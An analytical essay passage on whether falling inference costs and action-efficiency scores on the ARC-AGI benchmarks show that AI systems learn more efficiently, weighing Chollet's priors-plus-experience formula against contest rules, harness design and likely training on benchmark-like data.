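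Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that the cost recurs with every use, but disputes that it stays high. Ord's cost data covered only models that were the best available at release, so they could not show how much the cost of a given ability falls afterwards. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. Because its tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold, which is still a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also calls the 10,000-fold estimate fragile, because it depends on slopes read from a few points on a chart whose horizontal axis has no numbers.

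Epoch acknowledges limits to its reply in the same post. A model can probably shrink only so far before it loses its general abilities, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models. Epoch's earlier estimate that prices were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone, was especially vulnerable to this problem and did not account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

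Ord and Epoch largely describe different quantities, and Gundlach and colleagues measured both. The price of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. The pattern has continued on Chollet's newest test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives costs of $26,000 and $19,000 for two runs of an OpenAI model released in September 2026.

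Ord's quantity seems more relevant to the dispute about intelligence. Chollet's definition is about tasks that are new to the system, whereas prices have fallen most steeply for scores that some earlier model had already reached on a familiar kind of test. A model that solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for two cents may need thousands of dollars for a kind of puzzle that nobody has yet trained for. Epoch is right, however, that this cost would probably fall soon.

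### Which savings could reflect better learning

A fall in the cost per task means something different depending on which of its three factors has fallen.

The price per token is the easiest factor to set aside, since it depends on chips and margins, which have nothing to do with learning. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. Costs can also include waste. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that cost $38.99 per task on the semi-private puzzles and $19.69 on the public ones. The paper attributes the gap largely to failed requests to the models the system used, so the higher cost doesn't mean the system was half as intelligent on the semi-private puzzles. Even in the cheaper run, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed.

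Smaller models also lower the price per token. Making them does involve learning, but not in a way that supports the reply. Developers often make small models by distillation, which trains them to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues count this, along with better training data, as algorithmic progress. In Chollet's terms, both can give the model more priors, meaning more of the solution before it sees the task. Epoch observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, which we would expect if they had learned the larger model's answers without gaining all of its ability to find new ones.

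Using fewer tokens per sample is ambiguous for a similar reason. A model may need fewer tokens because it finds a puzzle's rule faster, or because it already knows many similar rules.

The disagreement is sharpest over the number of samples. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the 390-fold fall in cost from o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro largely to running fewer attempts in parallel, and deny that it reflects fundamentally more efficient reasoning. They infer this about GPT-5.2 Pro from the gap between o3-preview's two settings, and mostly hedge it with "likely" or "appears".

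The arithmetic supports the first half of their claim. If GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens had cost $80 per million, the price ARC Prize assumed for o3-preview, $11.64 would have bought about 145,000 tokens, fewer than in three of o3-preview's samples. Even at a tenth of that price, it would have bought about 1.5 million, compared with the 57 million used in o3-preview's large run. So unless GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens were very cheap, most of the saving must come from generating less text, whether through fewer attempts or shorter ones.

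The second half of the claim does not follow. In December 2024, OpenAI could cut o3-preview's cost 175-fold by dropping from 1,024 samples to 6, but the score fell by almost 12 points. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much as the 6-sample run and scored almost 15 points more. Running an old model fewer times cannot produce that result, so each attempt, or each token, must have become more likely to lead to the right answer.

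A defender of the newer models can therefore say that needing fewer attempts is itself a gain in efficiency, and in the ordinary sense of the word this is correct. Critics of o3 have particular reason to agree. If they count 1,024 samples against o3-preview because it had to process the same demonstrations 1,024 times, they should also count it in a model's favor when it processes them only once.

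When a model costs less to run because it needs fewer attempts, whether its *skill-acquisition* efficiency has improved depends on why its attempts got better. Suppose a model has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.1 in Chollet's formula, so its score is the generalization difficulty divided by 0.2. Its developer then trains it on many similar puzzles, which raises the priors to 0.4 and lets it answer in one attempt instead of a thousand. If nothing else changes, the bill falls a thousandfold, but the score becomes the difficulty divided by 0.5, which is 60% lower. If the developer had instead improved how the model works out an unfamiliar rule, the bill might have fallen just as far without lowering the score.

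No one can distinguish these two cases using the bills alone. Heavy practice on similar material is common among entrants to ARC Prize's contests. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winning team, which scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, relied on hundreds of thousands of artificially generated puzzles. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving came from such practice.

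## Measuring how efficiently a system learns, apart from price

Researchers cannot tell from price whether a system learns better or was better prepared. They can get a better idea by giving every system the same computer, restricting the data it learns from, or counting the moves it needs in an unfamiliar game.

### The same computer for every entrant

ARC Prize runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. Entrants' programs must solve hidden puzzles without internet access, which rules out commercial models such as o3 that run on their owners' servers. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that the ARC-AGI-2 rules allow a program four L4 graphics processors (a modest kind of AI chip) and at most twelve hours for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes each. ARC Prize (2025) valued the computing at about $50 per run, or 21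 cents per puzzle.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winner, an NVIDIA team called NVARC, scored 24.03% at 20 cents per puzzle. That price reflects the contest rather than NVARC's program, since any entry that ran for the full twelve hours would cost the same. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won with 91.25%. Three other teams also passed the contest's target of 85%. The chips and the hours were the same as in 2025, so neither cheaper computing nor longer runs can explain the rise.

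The limit is tight by o3-preview's standards. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that an open model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) can generate about 62,000 tokens per test grid in the time allowed. That is slightly more than o3-preview used for one of its 1,024 samples, and each token probably takes much less computation than one of o3-preview's.

The contest does not limit preparation. NVARC started from an existing language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on 3.26 million samples, mostly made from artificial puzzles. According to NVIDIA, the team moved the complex reasoning into this earlier stage, which did not count toward the contest's time limit. During the contest, the program also used test-time training, adjusting the network's weights on each new puzzle's demonstrations before answering. Unlike the contest, Chollet's formula would count the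 artificial puzzles against the system as priors.

Nguyen and Trinh's own entries suggest what can raise a score when the hardware is fixed. They improved NVARC's released model from 29.0% to 33.1% by training it further on 1,920 real puzzles and scheduling the work better. Adding 95,993 artificial puzzles did not help. They raised the 27-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 26.8% to 44.0%, mostly by making better use of the twelve hours, for instance by having the model write a program after each answer and checking the program against the demonstrations. A newer and larger model, cut down to fit the chips' memory, scored 56.7%.

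Most of the gain on the 27-billion-parameter model came from a better schedule, which is an improvement in method because it adds no knowledge of the puzzles. The gain from moving to the newer model is harder to interpret, because that model may reason better or its makers may have trained it on more material of this kind. The same uncertainty applies to Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not say how the winning system worked or what its training data contained.

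A program can even stay far under the contest's budget without any training data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 0.0035 cents each. Its designers gave it pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge, which are also priors, but of the kind Chollet meant test-takers to have.

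### Learning from a thousand puzzles

Some researchers limit the training data instead. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026), Mithil Vakde trained a small transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) from random initial weights, with no text from the internet. It trained on about a thousand puzzles for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The 67 cents includes the cost of training. ARC Prize's leaderboard leaves out that cost for commercial models, and Vakde complains about the omission.

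Vakde's network learns from the demonstrations of all the evaluation puzzles together, but never from their answers. Critics objected that test-time training normally deals with one puzzle at a time, which Vakde accepted as a valid but nuanced point. When he trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%. CompressARC, a tiny network that Chollet and colleagues describe, starts from random weights for each puzzle, uses only that puzzle, and also scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1. So more than half of Vakde's result depends on transferring something between puzzles. That is a reasonable ability to want in a learner, but it means the network's experience of each puzzle includes the others.

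Scores from these models come much closer to the 2019 definition than a dollar figure does, because anyone can list what the models learned from. That list omits the designer's choices, which are also priors. Vakde's network encodes position in a way that reflects the layout of the grids, and when he replaced this with a method that treats a grid as a single line of symbols, the score dropped to 24%. Nobody has measured how much of the solution such a choice supplies. The models are also very narrow, since Chollet's formula averages over a range of tasks and a network trained only on coloured grids can't do any other kind.

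These models did poorly at first on the harder test, ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's scored 7%, and the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, scored 8%. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. "From scratch" means only that the network did not start from an existing model. Its makers could have generated any number of practice puzzles, so its score is comparable to Vakde's only if they used similar data.

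The commercial models that score 90% or more on ARC-AGI-1 have had far more data to learn from. Chollet and colleagues conclude that how well current AI systems reason about a subject depends on how well their training covered it. They say human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way, which seems too strong, since people also reason better about familiar things.

ARC Prize (2025) found a direct sign that the coverage includes ARC itself. Its test gives a model the grids as arrays of digits, with no mention of ARC or of colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours those digits stand for in ARC. If the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, training heavily on the public ones will raise the score on both, even if the hidden ones have not leaked. ARC Prize believes this is happening on ARC-AGI-1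 and ARC-AGI-2, but cannot tell whether developers intend it or how much it helps.

Vakde goes further and argues that language models have learned to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general. His evidence is that reasoning models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared, and that models without the later stages of training still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. The first fact fits his view, but a simpler explanation is that ARC-AGI-2 is harder, since the average human test-taker also does worse on it.

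### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize distinguishes cost, which measures the computing a system uses, from action efficiency, which measures how much experience of the game it needs. Its earlier leaderboards blurred this distinction. Action efficiency is the closest figure ARC Prize publishes to the $E$ in Chollet's formula.

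To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A model's score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how its moves compare with that baseline, so a model that finishes every level inefficiently still loses marks. A model that used about half as many moves as people scored just under 100%, so beating the baseline seems to earn little or nothing extra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%, which makes the standard higher than "median" suggests.

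The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Bigio and Sanders attributed much of the low score to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, a technique called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

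ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the provider adapter, it uses memory features built by its developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At maximum effort with the adapter, it scored 98.6% and used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with an average of 51.7% fewer per level. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal.

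ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, even in games the AI could finish. It now describes a more binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics uses about as few actions as a person. Brute-force methods still need many more actions.

Which of Astra's two scores better reflects its ability to learn depends on what counts as the system. If it is the model alone, the standard harness fairly tests whether the model can decide what to remember, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass that test. But the human players kept their thoughts between moves, so the adapter gives a closer comparison with people.

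The human side of the comparison also has weaknesses. ARC Prize paid players for completing games, regardless of how many moves they took. With no penalty for extra moves, players may have tried things out instead of thinking ahead, in which case the baseline overstates how much experience people need. The models had no information about how ARC Prize would score them either, but they can reason at length before every move, and action efficiency does not count that reasoning.

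The bill does. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 games of the semi-private set:

$$\frac{18{,}817}{55} \approx 342 \text{ dollars per game}$$

ARC Prize paid people $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempted game, before a bonus of $5 for each game completed. Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much as a person. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game if bought as electricity, which would make Astra about half a million times as expensive. ARC Prize considers this the closer comparison, but it compares the cost of a person's energy with Astra's retail price, when it should use Astra's own electricity use.

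Measured by actions, Astra learned these games with less experience than the median person, but it was far less efficient by cost. In the standard harness, its run with no reasoning before each move cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while its run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. Longer reasoning per move made the whole run cheaper, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. For o3-preview, by contrast, higher scores always cost more.

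A high score doesn't require a bill like Astra's, either. ARC Prize also holds an offline contest on ARC-AGI-3, which Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026*. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that contest entries run on a single graphics processor and that early attempts with open models scored almost nothing. At mid-year, ARC Prize (2026) described Tufa Labs' leading entry as a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem and writes Python code to play it. The contest's hidden games and harness differ from those in the commercial tests, so the 72.56% doesn't rank the team above GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3%. But the result does suggest that a system can achieve good action efficiency on a very modest computer.

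### Is training experience or upbringing?

Action efficiency counts only the actions taken after the game starts. It leaves out whatever Astra learned in training and whatever the human players learned before the test. The main remaining dispute is whether this is fair.

A defender of the models can compare training to human evolution and upbringing. When we measure how efficiently a person learns, we don't count the millions of years that shaped the brain, or a childhood spent handling objects and, very likely, playing video games. On this view, a trained model is the machine's starting point, and the test should measure what it learns from there. A critic replies that training is learning, on a scale no person could match, and that if a model has practised thousands of similar games, that practice should count as part of the experience it needed.

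Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together in the denominator, so classifying training as one or the other matters less than it seems. Training lowers the score either way, but only to the extent that it is relevant to the task. For a sliding-block game, practice on a thousand similar games could lower a model's score far more than training on a library of history books.

With invented numbers, suppose a person comes to a game with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, and a model needs only half that experience, 0.1. If the generalization difficulty is the same for both, they are equally intelligent when

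$$P_{\text{model}} + 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.2$$

so the model's priors would have to be 0.2. If the model knew less than that beforehand, it is the more intelligent of the two, and if it knew more, the person is. Astra's lead in moves therefore settles the question only if its relevant knowledge was not much greater than a person's. The public games had been available for about six months when OpenAI released Astra, and outsiders cannot check how much practice of this kind the model had. Like the grid puzzles, the games limit what a player needs to know, not what a player already knows.

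One way around the difficulty is to compare a learner with itself. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, give a system a stream of 200 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in which the same rules return with new grids. The system pays one point for each demonstration it requests and one for each wrong answer, and a failure costs the full sixteen, much as Chollet once suggested for an interactive version of his test. They then freeze the system and test it on puzzles with rules it has never met. If $U$ is the share of the budget it spends there, and $U_0$ the share that the same system spends with its memory wiped before every puzzle, the gain from learning is

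$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

The model's initial knowledge affects both terms, so $S$ isolates what it learned along the way. Letting models keep notes between puzzles saved little or nothing on new rules. Updating a small model's weights during the stream saved 29%, with a 95% interval from 23% to 35%. But that model learned by imitating a stronger one, so some of the saving came from the stronger model's knowledge. The measure also doesn't show how a model acquired its initial abilities, which is what the argument over Astra is about.

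### A new test after each success

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalization, but not AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its main reason is the test's narrow scope, and it does not give the $19,000 as a reason. The games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and contain no chance, while the real world is complex and open-ended. ARC Prize also says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer it hired for the project, had said the same in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*, before any model beat the test.

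ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and critics have long complained that it moves the goalposts whenever a model succeeds. Vakde replies that the first test is older than large language models, and that the second and third were each announced before models had mastered the previous one. The 2024 post on o3's scores already promised ARC-AGI-2. The practice also follows from Chollet's criterion that AGI will have arrived when we can no longer devise tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Anyone who accepts that criterion has to keep trying to devise such tasks. ARC Prize's 2025 review likewise describes the method as improving the tests until the gap between people and AI closes.

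The forecasts have held up less well than the method. ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It also wrote in December 2025 that high accuracy on the grid puzzles was mainly a matter of engineering, while efficiency still required new science and ideas. A year later, four teams had passed 85% within the contest's limits, so either the new ideas came quickly or engineering was enough.

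ARC-AGI-4 may make the criterion harder to defend. According to Faisal, it will aim at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Ordinary people solved the earlier tests without training, so a model's failure showed that it lacked something people have. If most people cannot do the new tasks either, failure will no longer show this, and it will be harder to answer the charge that the goalposts have moved.
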